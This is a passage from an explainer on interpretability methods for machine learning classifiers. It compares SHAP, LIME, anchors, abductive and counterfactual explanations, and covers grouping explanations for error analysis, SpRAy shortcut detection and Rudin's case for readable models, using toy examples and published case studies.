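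The choice of output matters as much as the choice of baseline. Kumar and Chandran (2021) found in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* that the sign of a feature's Shapley value and the identity of the top feature can change depending on whether the output is a probability p, its log-odds (log(p/(1 − p))) or the final decision. In the toy case, with both words deleted as the baseline, "bad" gets 0 for the probability, −0.20 for the log-odds and +0.50 for the final decision, with positive counted as 1 and negative as 0.

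### The dispute over relevance

Deleting "bad" from the toy review makes the label negative, so a reader would be wrong to take the word's score of zero to mean that it played no part. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) base a general objection on mismatches like this one. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label, whatever values the other features take. They hold that irrelevant features should get no credit and relevant ones should get some, and they show that Shapley values can break both rules.

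One of their examples has four features, each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 when feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. They explain the prediction for an input with four zeros, which is 0. The values of features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee that output, and changing any one of them flips it. Feature 1 makes no difference, because the output is 0 whenever the other three are 0. But feature 1 gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. The baseline is the average output over all 16 inputs, and knowing that feature 1 is 0 raises the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8.

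Feature 1 neither keeps the output at 0 nor can change it. For this reason, Marques-Silva and Huang reject the possible defence that the score's positive sign, alongside a prediction of 0, gives the reader enough information.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an even smaller example, this time with a numerical output:

| | Feature 2 is 0 | Feature 2 is 1 |
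|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 is 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 is 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, feature 1 alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and feature 2's is 0.25. Fixing feature 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if feature 2 is unknown and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if feature 2 is known. The two changes cancel, as they do for "bad".

To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. Because a single input is enough to count a function, the share of inputs affected is much lower. By their totals, it happened for 10% of all inputs, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for only about one input in 630. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva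 (2023) then examined two decision trees from the literature, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7% of the possible inputs to the first tree and about 17% for the second. Both papers treat every possible input as equally likely, though some may never occur in practice.

Huang and Marques-Silva answer several criticisms of their work. One is that other versions of the Shapley value exist, but their early experiments suggested that versions with a single baseline produce even more mismatches. Another is that small examples may not represent real classifiers, but in their view one counterexample is enough to refute a theory. The most serious criticism is that Shapley values and relevance may be two different measures. They reply that they cannot imagine a useful meaning for a score that gives zero to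 the only feature that matters. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who defended Shapley explanations in 2010 on the grounds that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

That claim is true only in a narrow sense. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set of other features, which is a much stricter condition than irrelevance. A feature can also get zero because its effects cancel, so a zero score doesn't show that the feature adds nothing. Relevance also depends on the decision threshold, because it concerns the label. If the toy classifier's threshold were 0.35, "not" alone would guarantee a positive label, since the probability would be 0.4 or 0.8. "Bad" would then be irrelevant, in agreement with its score of zero, even though the classifier's probabilities would be unchanged. The criticism that these are two different measures is therefore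 right. But the objection still matters in practice, because many people will read a ranking of features as a ranking of what could change the outcome, which SHAP does not provide.

The critics have since narrowed their objection. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, in *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (2024), blamed the value function rather than Shapley's formula. The critics also answered another criticism in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), which concedes that the early examples treated classes as numbers and adds examples whose output is a real number that varies continuously.

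Their replacement value function is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. For "not bad", only the two words together guarantee the label, so each gets 0.5. Marques-Silva, Huang and Letoffe (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, turned this into a tool called nuSHAP. In the 2026 paper, Létoffé and colleagues compared its top-ranked features with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and reported "essentially no correlation". Their averages are more mixed, ranging from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of flowers, though high overlap is easier to reach when there are only a few features to rank. Low overlap shows only that the two tools measure different things, which nobody disputes.

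Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of studies that rely on SHAP, whose founding paper had been cited over 34,000 times by May 2025. Mindful Modeler's essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* takes a milder view. It accepts criticisms of SHAP and similar methods mostly as guidance for future research, and argues for using imperfect methods in the meantime.

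### Conditions that keep the label

The minimal sets that define relevance can themselves serve as explanations, called abductive explanations. Each is a set of features whose values guarantee the label for every possible input that shares them, and dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. In the toy case, the explanation is the rule that a review containing both "not" and "bad" is positive. The rule needs both words because a review with only one of them is negative.

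Finding one such set takes a single pass through the features. The procedure starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any input that agrees on the features still fixed gets a different label. If one does, the procedure fixes the released feature again. The features still fixed at the end are an abductive explanation.

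A prediction can have several. Huang and Marques-Silva work through one possible patient for the diagnostic tree, who is over five years old, lives in a city, and has petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), a stiff neck, seizures and a headache, but no vomiting. Four minimal sets each guarantee the tree's prediction:

- petechiae
- age and stiff neck
- age and absence of vomiting
- age, place of residence, seizures and headache

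Place of residence is relevant because it appears in the last set, yet its Shapley value is 0. The paper counts this as a failure of Shapley values. The example also shows that relevance can be a weak property, since petechiae alone settle the prediction and the only set that includes residence needs three other facts as well. A doctor would probably prefer the one-item explanation, but the definition does not rank the four explanations.

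Each check behind the guarantee requires a proof about all possible inputs, so the method needs the classifier's internals in a form that a logic program can handle. The proofs are quick for decision trees and some other families, but they can take impractically long for more complex models. Létoffé and colleagues describe a version that works on any classifier by checking only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, but its guarantee covers only that sample.

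Ribeiro and colleagues introduced anchors in *Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2018). An anchor is a rule, such as "the review contains 'not' and 'bad'", that holds for the input and nearly always keeps the label the same when the rest of the input varies. A rule's precision is the share of perturbations satisfying it that get the original label. A rule qualifies if its precision is very likely to be above a chosen level, often 95%. Among the qualifying rules, the method looks for the one with the greatest coverage, meaning that it applies to the most inputs. The search starts from an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the most promising candidates, drawing more perturbations where the evidence is still unclear.

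Suppose the perturbations of "not bad" include each free word half the time. The empty rule then has a precision of 25%, since only one of the four versions is positive. "Not" alone and "bad" alone each reach 50%, and the two together reach 100%, so the anchor is the same as the abductive explanation. If the perturbations kept each free word 19 times out of 20, "not" alone would reach 95% and might qualify as an anchor. An anchor's precision therefore depends on both the classifier and the perturbations. Marques-Silva and Huang point out that an anchor may be unsound as a logical rule, meaning that some input satisfies it but gets a different label. The definition of an anchor allows this, but it could mislead a user who reads an anchor as a firm rule.

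Unlike LIME, anchors show which inputs an explanation applies to. An anchor's rule applies to any review that meets its conditions, whereas a LIME coefficient of 0.70 for "not" doesn't show whether it would hold in the next review.

### Changes that flip the label

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would produce a different label, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $3,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularized the idea in 2017, partly as a way for people to contest automated decisions. Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured, since $3,000 more income and two more years in a job have no common unit. One simple measure is the number of features changed. In the toy case, two counterfactuals tie under this measure because deleting either word changes the label.

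Counterfactuals and abductive explanations are closely linked. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to flip the label while all the others stay fixed. Every abductive explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, because fixing the features in an abductive explanation must rule out every way of changing the label. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that the features in contrastive explanations are exactly the relevant ones. A minimal counterfactual therefore never changes an irrelevant feature, even one with the highest Shapley value.

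A second toy classifier makes the link easier to see. It labels a review positive if the review contains "wonderful", "superb" or both. For a review with both words:

| | "not bad": both words needed | "wonderful, superb": either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanations | "not" and "bad" together | "wonderful"; "superb" |
| Smallest removals that flip the label | "not"; "bad" | "wonderful" and "superb" together |
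| Shapley values for the label | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, although the two classifiers combine their words in opposite ways. nuSHAP's corrected scores would also be 0.5 each. Any method that gives one number per word risks losing this distinction, which matters to someone who wants to know whether editing one word will change the result.

Martens and Provost designed a counterfactual method for text in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), two years before LIME. Their explanation is a minimal set of words whose removal changes the document's label. In one application, it identified words without which a classifier would not have flagged a web page as adult content for advertisers to avoid. The search first removes each word in turn. If no single removal changes the label, it takes the word whose removal lowered the score most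 and tries removing each other word along with it, and so on. For a page of 100 different words and an explanation of three, this could take as few as 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 queries, while testing all sets of up to three words would take 166,750. The search may miss the smallest set when words interact, because removing two words together can change the label even if removing either one alone has no effect.

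The method cannot explain a label that the classifier gives by default. The toy classifier labels a review negative if it contains neither "not" nor "bad", and removing words from such a review cannot change the label. A counterfactual that also allowed additions would work, because adding both words changes the label.

None of these conditions measures how far the probability moves. Removing "bad" from the toy review lowers the probability to 0.4, just below the threshold, and removing "not" lowers it to 0.1, but both count equally as explanations. Shapley values and LIME coefficients do reflect the size of the change, although they reduce it to one number per word.

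### The question each method answers, and its cost

In the table, M is the number of features, and a query is one run of the classifier on one input. The answers for "not bad" use the toy classifier's original threshold of 0.5, and a word is made absent by deleting it.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for "not bad" | Cost in model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which weighted linear model best imitates the classifier on perturbations of this input? | "not" 0.70, "bad" 0.40 with the default text kernel | 5,000 by default for text |
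| Exact Shapley values | How much of the gap between prediction and baseline does each feature get under the axioms? | "not" 0.3, "bad" 0 | 2 to the power of M, for each baseline input |
| Kernel SHAP | The same, usually by estimate | The same | By default about 2M + 2,048, for each baseline input |
| TreeSHAP | The same, for tree ensembles only | Not applicable | None, but needs the trees |
| Anchors | Which features nearly always keep the label? | "not" and "bad" together | Varies; rises with the precision and certainty required |
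| Abductive explanation | Which features guarantee the label? | "not" and "bad" together | None, but needs about M proofs from the classifier's internals |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that flips the label? | Delete "not", or delete "bad" | Varies with the search method |
| Martens and Provost's removal | Which words must go for the label to change? | "not", or "bad" | About M for each word in the explanation, if the search goes straight there |

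## The view that explanations should be pooled and read beside class-level results

Some researchers think it matters less which explanation method is best than how many predictions people examine with it. In their view, a single explanation may show what mattered for one review, but not how many other reviews are like it. A confusion matrix counts every error but doesn't explain why any of them happened. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe a set of explanations as "complementary" to summary figures such as accuracy.

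Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a classifier that relies on a spurious feature can still produce sensible explanations, because not every input contains that feature. Suppose one in five photographs of a class carries a printed mark and the classifier relies on it. Someone who reads five randomly chosen explanations has about a one in three chance of seeing no sign of the mark (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Reading twenty would cut the chance to about 1%, but reading twenty for every class takes a long time, and the reader still wouldn't know how often the mark leads to errors. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to select, group or average explanations.

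### Choosing which explanations to read

SP-LIME selects explanations for someone who has time to read only a fixed number of them, B. It first runs LIME on every input and collects the results in an explanation matrix W, with a row for each document and a column for each word. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's coefficient in the explanation of document i, ignoring its sign, or zero if the word is not in that explanation. Each word then gets an importance score:

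Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

Words that appear in many explanations score higher. The coverage of a set of documents V is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V, W, I) = Σ Iⱼ, over every word j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V

Each word counts once, so a second document with the same explanation adds nothing.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with five documents and five words, using 1 for a word that is in the explanation and 0 for one that is not. This matrix fits their description:

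| | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Document 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the reader has time for two documents. Documents 2 and 3 tie for the highest coverage, at 2 + 1.41 = 3.41, and SP-LIME picks document 2. Document 3 would now add nothing, because the reader has already seen f2 and f3. Document 1 would add 1 and document 5 would add 2, so SP-LIME picks document 5. Together, documents 2 and 5 cover every word except f1.

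This procedure is greedy because each step takes the document that adds the most coverage at that point. Checking every possible set is infeasible for large collections, since there are more than 10²³ ways to choose 10 documents from 1,000. But a document never adds more coverage later than it would have earlier, a property called submodularity (the "SP" stands for "submodular pick"). For such problems, a known theorem guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with B documents. In the example, the greedy pair is the best one.

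SP-LIME's selections can have high coverage and still not show the reader the classifier's worst faults. A spurious word that affects only a few documents has low importance, so SP-LIME is likely to leave it out, as it did f1. Because the matrix ignores signs, a word that counts for a class in half the documents and against it in the other half looks the same as one that always counts for it. SP-LIME also ignores the true labels, so it would select the same documents if every prediction were wrong. A developer could take the labels into account by running it separately on each cell of the confusion matrix, for instance on the 100 negative film reviews that the classifier labelled positive. Ribeiro and colleagues did not try this, but they found that SP-LIME's selections helped people choose the better of two classifiers more often than random selections did.

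SP-LIME can also be slow, because LIME has to explain every input before SP-LIME can select any. Ribeiro and colleagues report ten minutes per image for the Inception network, so explaining 1,000 photographs would take about a week. Images also lack shared columns for the matrix, because a patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest matching patches by properties such as colour, but leave that to future work.

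### Computing accuracy for each explanation

Grouping predictions by their explanations does make use of the true labels. In the invented test set of 1,000 film reviews, the classifier labelled 550 reviews positive and was right about 450 of them. Suppose a developer finds, for each of the 550, the smallest set of words whose removal would change the label. For 80 reviews, that set is the single word "original":

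| Reviews labelled positive | Number | Truly positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by "original" | 80 | 20 | 25.0% |
| All others | 470 | 430 | 91.5% |
| Total | 550 | 450 | 81.8% |

Reviews labelled positive because of the word "original" make up 15% of the positive labels but 60 of the 100 false positives. Reading a few of them might show that they are about remakes and were written by people who preferred the original film. The confusion matrix shows only the 100 errors. An explanation of one such review would show the word "original", but not that labels that depend on it are usually wrong.

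The developer could look for more reviews of remakes to train on, or reverse the label for this group. Reversing all 80 labels would raise accuracy from 85% to 89% and lower recall for positive reviews from 90% to 86%. The developer would need to check these figures on new reviews, because they found the group by searching this test set.

Small groups need particular care because they can look bad by chance. If each positive label has an 81.8% chance of being right, a group of five will contain two or fewer correct labels about 4.5% of the time, or in about two of every 50 groups.

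A group's precision is calculated from the labels, so it doesn't depend on whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights content words when the model is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Grouping predictions by these explanations would separate all the right answers from all the wrong ones. An unfaithful explanation can therefore still be useful for sorting errors, but it becomes a problem when the developer treats the shared explanation as the cause of the errors and tries to fix that supposed cause.

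Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, built a tool for this kind of analysis. It covers global, class and single-input results, and adds a level for groups between the last two. The first screen shows the confusion matrix and the distribution of prediction scores. The second lists each explanation with how many cases share it and how many of those the classifier got right and wrong. Selecting a group opens the third screen, which shows its individual cases feature by feature. Krause and colleagues had earlier grouped cases by prediction score alone, but found that those groups mostly reflected the structure of the data rather than how the classifier made its decisions.

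The explanations are Martens and Provost's minimal removal sets, with changes to ensure that every case gets one. If no removal changes the label, the explanation is all the features present. If removing any single feature would leave the score unchanged, the search removes one at random, continues, and later restores any features that did not matter. Computing the explanations can take several hours even for a small dataset.

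### The hospital that wanted to predict admissions

Krause and colleagues developed the tool with a doctor and a machine learning expert at NYU Langone Medical Center. When the emergency department admits a patient, preparing a bed takes about two hours, and the patient meanwhile occupies an emergency bed. The hospital wanted to predict admissions earlier, using only the medications doctors had ordered, because these are the first recorded sign of how serious a case is.

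The data covered 5,980 patients, 28% of whom the hospital admitted, and 398 medications, each recorded as given or not. The team trained several models on 1,196 patients and tested them on the other 4,784. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who went home. Random guessing gives 0.5. A small neural network reached 0.80 on the test patients, and two other models reached 0.79.

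The team then looked at explanations shared by more than 20 patients. The right-hand column follows from the counts they published:

| Explanation | Patients | Admitted | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride | 313 | 99 (32%) | 213 (68%) |
| Ibuprofen | 231 | 13 (6%) | 218 (94%) |
| Vancomycin | 185 | 136 (74%) | 136 (74%) |
| Diatrizoate meglumine | 103 | 31 (30%) | 65 (63%) |

Two of these made medical sense, since ibuprofen treats pain that often turns out to be harmless and vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections. The most common explanation, sodium chloride, did not, because it is the salt solution in an intravenous drip and on its own only hydrates the patient. The odds of admission in this group were about 1.2 times those of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The third screen showed that the network predicted admission when the drip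 came with certain other drugs and discharge when it came alone. Predicting discharge for all 313 patients would have been right for 214 of them, one more than the network got right.

Diatrizoate meglumine is a contrast medium that patients receive before a scan. Its use shows that a doctor suspected something, but not what the scan found. In this group, the network did worse than predicting discharge for everyone, which would have been right for 72 of the 103 patients. Patients in another group had received only two drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease. The hospital had admitted some and sent others home, but their records were identical, so no model could have distinguished between them.

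The team concluded that the model needed more information, and collected a new dataset of 154,580 patients that also included final diagnoses. With medications alone, the best AUC on the new data was 0.68. A spike in the score distribution led the team to a group of about 62,800 patients, half the test set, with no recorded medication. The hospital had admitted 11,393 of them, which suggested a recording error. The first dataset had not included such patients, and leaving them out brought the AUC back to 0.80.

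Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88, but nearly all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses such as sepsis, and most medications had disappeared. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis, so the network's predictions in effect reflected how often the hospital admits people with each diagnosis. The most common explanation was the diagnosis "Unspecified", which the team traced to an old policy that let doctors leave out the diagnosis if they admitted the patient. The team judged the model based on medications alone to be more useful, even though its AUC was lower.

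This example is persuasive, but it is a single case study, and the doctor and the machine learning expert co-wrote the paper. Krause and colleagues did not compare their tool with simpler methods. Counting the patients without medication would have revealed that problem without any explanations. The leak is better evidence for grouping, because it appeared as a change in what the predictions depended on, though recognizing it took someone who knew when doctors make their diagnoses. The groups of more than 20 patients covered only 2,201 of the 4,784 test patients. The rest had explanations shared by too few patients for accuracy figures to mean much.

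### Clustering the explanations of one class

Krause and colleagues group cases only if their explanations contain exactly the same features. This is impossible for photographs, because their explanations are usually heatmaps showing how much each pixel contributed, and no two heatmaps are identical. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) instead groups heatmaps by similarity, using a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

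The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that needs access to the classifier's internals. It passes the output back through the network one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the next layer. The shares in each layer add up to the output, so the pixels' scores do too.

SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of one class and shrinks them all to the same small size. It then links each heatmap to those most like it and uses spectral clustering to find clusters with few links between them. Spectral clustering produces a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and a jump in their size suggests how many clusters to look for. For example, if there are four clusters, the first four eigenvalues are zero when the clusters are completely separate, or close to zero when they are nearly separate, and the fifth is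 clearly larger. A person then looks at each cluster and decides whether it represents a sensible way to recognize the class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps for "horse" fell into four clusters. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one for upright photographs and one for wide ones, it relied on a small copyright mark in the corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the mark. Cutting it out greatly weakened the prediction of "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". The problem did not show up in the class-level results because the classifier had scored well on horses in ordinary testing.

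This is the method's best-known result, but Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the copyright mark by reading single heatmaps. Their second discovery is stronger evidence for clustering. They had also trained a deep neural network on the photographs, and it did not rely on the copyright mark. They found nothing suspicious when they read its heatmaps for all 20 classes. SpRAy then revealed that the network recognized some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges to make each picture square. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output.

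Other researchers have since found similar shortcuts. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) found that systems for detecting unusual images can also rely on watermarks. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and averages the heatmaps within each cluster to show which regions the classifier used. It attributes a shortcut to the routine step of removing the skull from the image.

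Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy recovers a spurious feature when researchers already know which images contain it. Most of their datasets had 1,000 training and validation images in total, with only 10 in each group that broke the spurious pattern. When the feature was the brightness of a plain background, SpRAy sorted nearly every image correctly. It did much worse on photographs of faces in which most smiling people had a bold watermark and most others had a faint one. It put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold group, but only 6 of them belonged there. In a hair-colour task where the spurious feature was the person's sex, SpRAy produced no usable clusters.

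These were harsh conditions, since ten images are far fewer than a fifth of a class. The clusters that SpRAy did find may also have been real shortcuts, just not the ones under study. It often sorted the hair-colour photographs by background colour, and it separated some tissue images that had a black bar across them, all from the same class. The amount of human help it needed is more worrying. Standard clustering programs almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the boundaries by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't know what to look for would have got the same results. SpRAy therefore seems useful for suggesting possible shortcuts, but finding none is weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

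The same idea works for tables of numbers. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, Lin and Fukuyama (2026) invented a dataset with three classes and ten features, of which only the first two mattered. A case usually belonged to class 1 if both were positive, class 2 if both were negative, and class 3 if they had opposite signs, so there were two routes into class 3. A neural network identified class 3 with 96% precision and 94% recall, but these figures combine the two routes. The raw data showed no clusters, but when Lin and Fukuyama plotted each case by its SHAP values, class 3 split into two. They knew in advance that the two routes existed, and they warn that the plotting method can create false clusters.

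### What averaging hides

The usual way to pool SHAP values is to average them. A SHAP bar chart shows the mean absolute value for each feature, which ignores whether the feature raised or lowered each prediction. In Lin and Fukuyama's experiment, the bar chart correctly showed that the first two features mattered most, but it could not show the two routes to class 3.

The toy classifier for "not bad" shows what the different averages leave out. With the average over the four possible reviews as the baseline, the SHAP values are:

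| Words in the review | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| "not" alone | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| "bad" alone | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Both | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Judged by the plain average, both words seem not to matter. With the average of absolute values, a reader can see that both do, but not that "bad" raises the prediction in one review and lowers it in another. A SHAP summary plot keeps more detail. Each feature has a row with one dot per prediction, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's own value. The row for "bad" would have dots for reviews containing the word at both −0.10 and +0.10. A reader could see that the word's effect varies, but not that it depends on "not".

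In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured what averaging loses inside a language model. They used GPT-2 Small, an early model, and sentences from film reviews. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, converted the model's internal state into 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained small classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and computed SHAP values for the probes. They then switched off individual features and measured how much this changed GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

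For 100 sentences, they compared these measured effects with two sets of scores, the SHAP values for that sentence (local) and the average SHAP values over 2,000 sentences (global). Local values at first seemed far better at identifying the features with large effects. But many features with high global scores were inactive in the sentence at hand, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features only, the rank correlations with the measured effects were:

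| | Local SHAP | Global SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, linear probe | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of effect, neural network probe | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of effect, linear probe | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of effect, neural network probe | 0.09 | −0.44 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ranked the features in the same order as their effects, and a negative correlation means that they tended towards the reverse order. The global values did at least as well on the size of the effects, and clearly better for the neural network probe, but their correlations on direction were negative. Averaging therefore seems to preserve which features matter in general but lose the direction of each feature's effect in a particular sentence.

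The local values also did poorly, with correlations of at most 0.20. Part of the problem may lie outside SHAP. The SHAP values explain the probes, but Xie and Al-Moubayed measured effects on GPT-2's own output, and a perfect explanation of a probe could still be a poor guide to the language model. They also averaged the signed values, whereas the usual bar chart averages absolute values, so their result on size may not apply to those charts. They tested only one model, one layer and one task.

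### Current tools for error analysis

Visual tools for inspecting models are now their own research field. Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, reviewed 143 papers published between 2016 and 2022. Many tools look for slices, which are subsets of the data with unusually high error rates. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), developers can pick slices by hand, cluster the data, or train a decision tree to find where errors are concentrated. They can then apply a feature importance method to the misclassified cases.

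A slice might contain all reviews with the word "original", while the explanation group in the earlier example contained only reviews whose label depended on that word. Slices take less computation and require no assumptions about the explanation method. However, the classifier may fail on a slice because of another feature its members share.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses SHAP and another attribution method to explain examples of a harmful-content classifier's true positives, false positives and false negatives separately. It selects predictions the classifier was confident about, to avoid borderline cases. This makes sense for finding systematic mistakes, but it could miss an error that mostly produces borderline scores.

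*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups a classifier's errors by its predictions about concepts that people can name. In one group, the model misclassified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting the concept "medium size". Rival tools often use a second model to describe what a group of errors has in common, and *CB-SLICE* warns that the second model's biases can distort the description. Its approach avoids this risk but works only for models that predict such concepts.

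Text written by language models is harder to sort, because an answer can be wrong in many ways and a confusion matrix needs a fixed set of classes. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) has a language model read each incorrect response, identify the first major error and give it a short title such as "Misinterpretation of concept". It then sorts the errors into categories, and developers can count the errors in each category much as they would in each cell of a confusion matrix. These diagnoses describe errors in the answers and are not evidence of what happened inside the model that wrote them.

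## The view that interpretable models or more testing should replace post-hoc explanation

Some researchers would rather not rely on post-hoc explanations at all, even grouped ones. Some want classifiers that people can understand directly, at least for decisions about health or liberty. Others would keep classifiers that nobody can understand directly and justify their use by testing.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

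The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if a company keeps it secret. An explanation, in Rudin's sense, is a second model that copies most of the black box's behaviour. If the copy were perfect, nobody would need the original, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and a defendant can't tell whether theirs is that case.

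Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Similarly, the "wonderful" and "Blu-ray" classifiers give identical labels using different features.

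Rudin's argument works best against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A statement about one prediction can be much shorter than the model and still be exactly true. Abductive explanations meet this standard, but they are often impractical for large neural networks. LIME and SHAP, the most widely used methods, do not guarantee exact truth, so the objection still applies to them.

Rudin also points to practical problems with COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. A judge who reads the rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it as well, but many judges may not know that.

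Rudin rejects the common assumption that readable models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives a theoretical reason. When outcomes are noisy, as with crime or illness, complex models tend to do worse on new data, so developers have to use simpler ones. Noise also makes many different models perform about equally well. If that set of good models is large enough, it probably includes a simple one, because simple functions can approximate many complex ones.

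Rudin accepts that this reasoning doesn't cover images and language, where neural networks dominate. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so its label has little noise. Rudin argued in an earlier paper that developers can still build some interpretability into image classifiers. One design compares parts of a photograph, such as a bird's beak, with typical examples, but a person must still judge whether the comparison makes sense. The theory also creates a difficulty for tabular data, because many equally accurate readable models may give different reasons for the same prediction. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that such models can differ greatly in which variables they rely on.

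### A model that people can read and edit

The generalized additive model is one kind of readable model. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, and fⱼ is the curve for feature j. Plotting the curve shows how each value of the feature affects the model's output. An extension, GA2M, adds terms fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs of features, and people can view these terms as heatmaps.

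The pair terms let such a model reproduce the toy classifier for film reviews. A review with neither "not" nor "bad" has log-odds of 0. The word "not" adds −0.4 and "bad" adds −2.2, so without a pair term, "not bad" would get −2.6, or a probability of 0.07. A pair term of +4.0 brings the total to 1.4 and the probability to 0.80, which is correct. A reader can see that "bad" lowers the score and that "not" reverses the effect, which a single number for "bad" can't show.

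*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) applied GA2M to a problem that an earlier project had failed to solve. In the 1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a separate system that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

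Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that used a model with this pattern to decide on admission could have sent them home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

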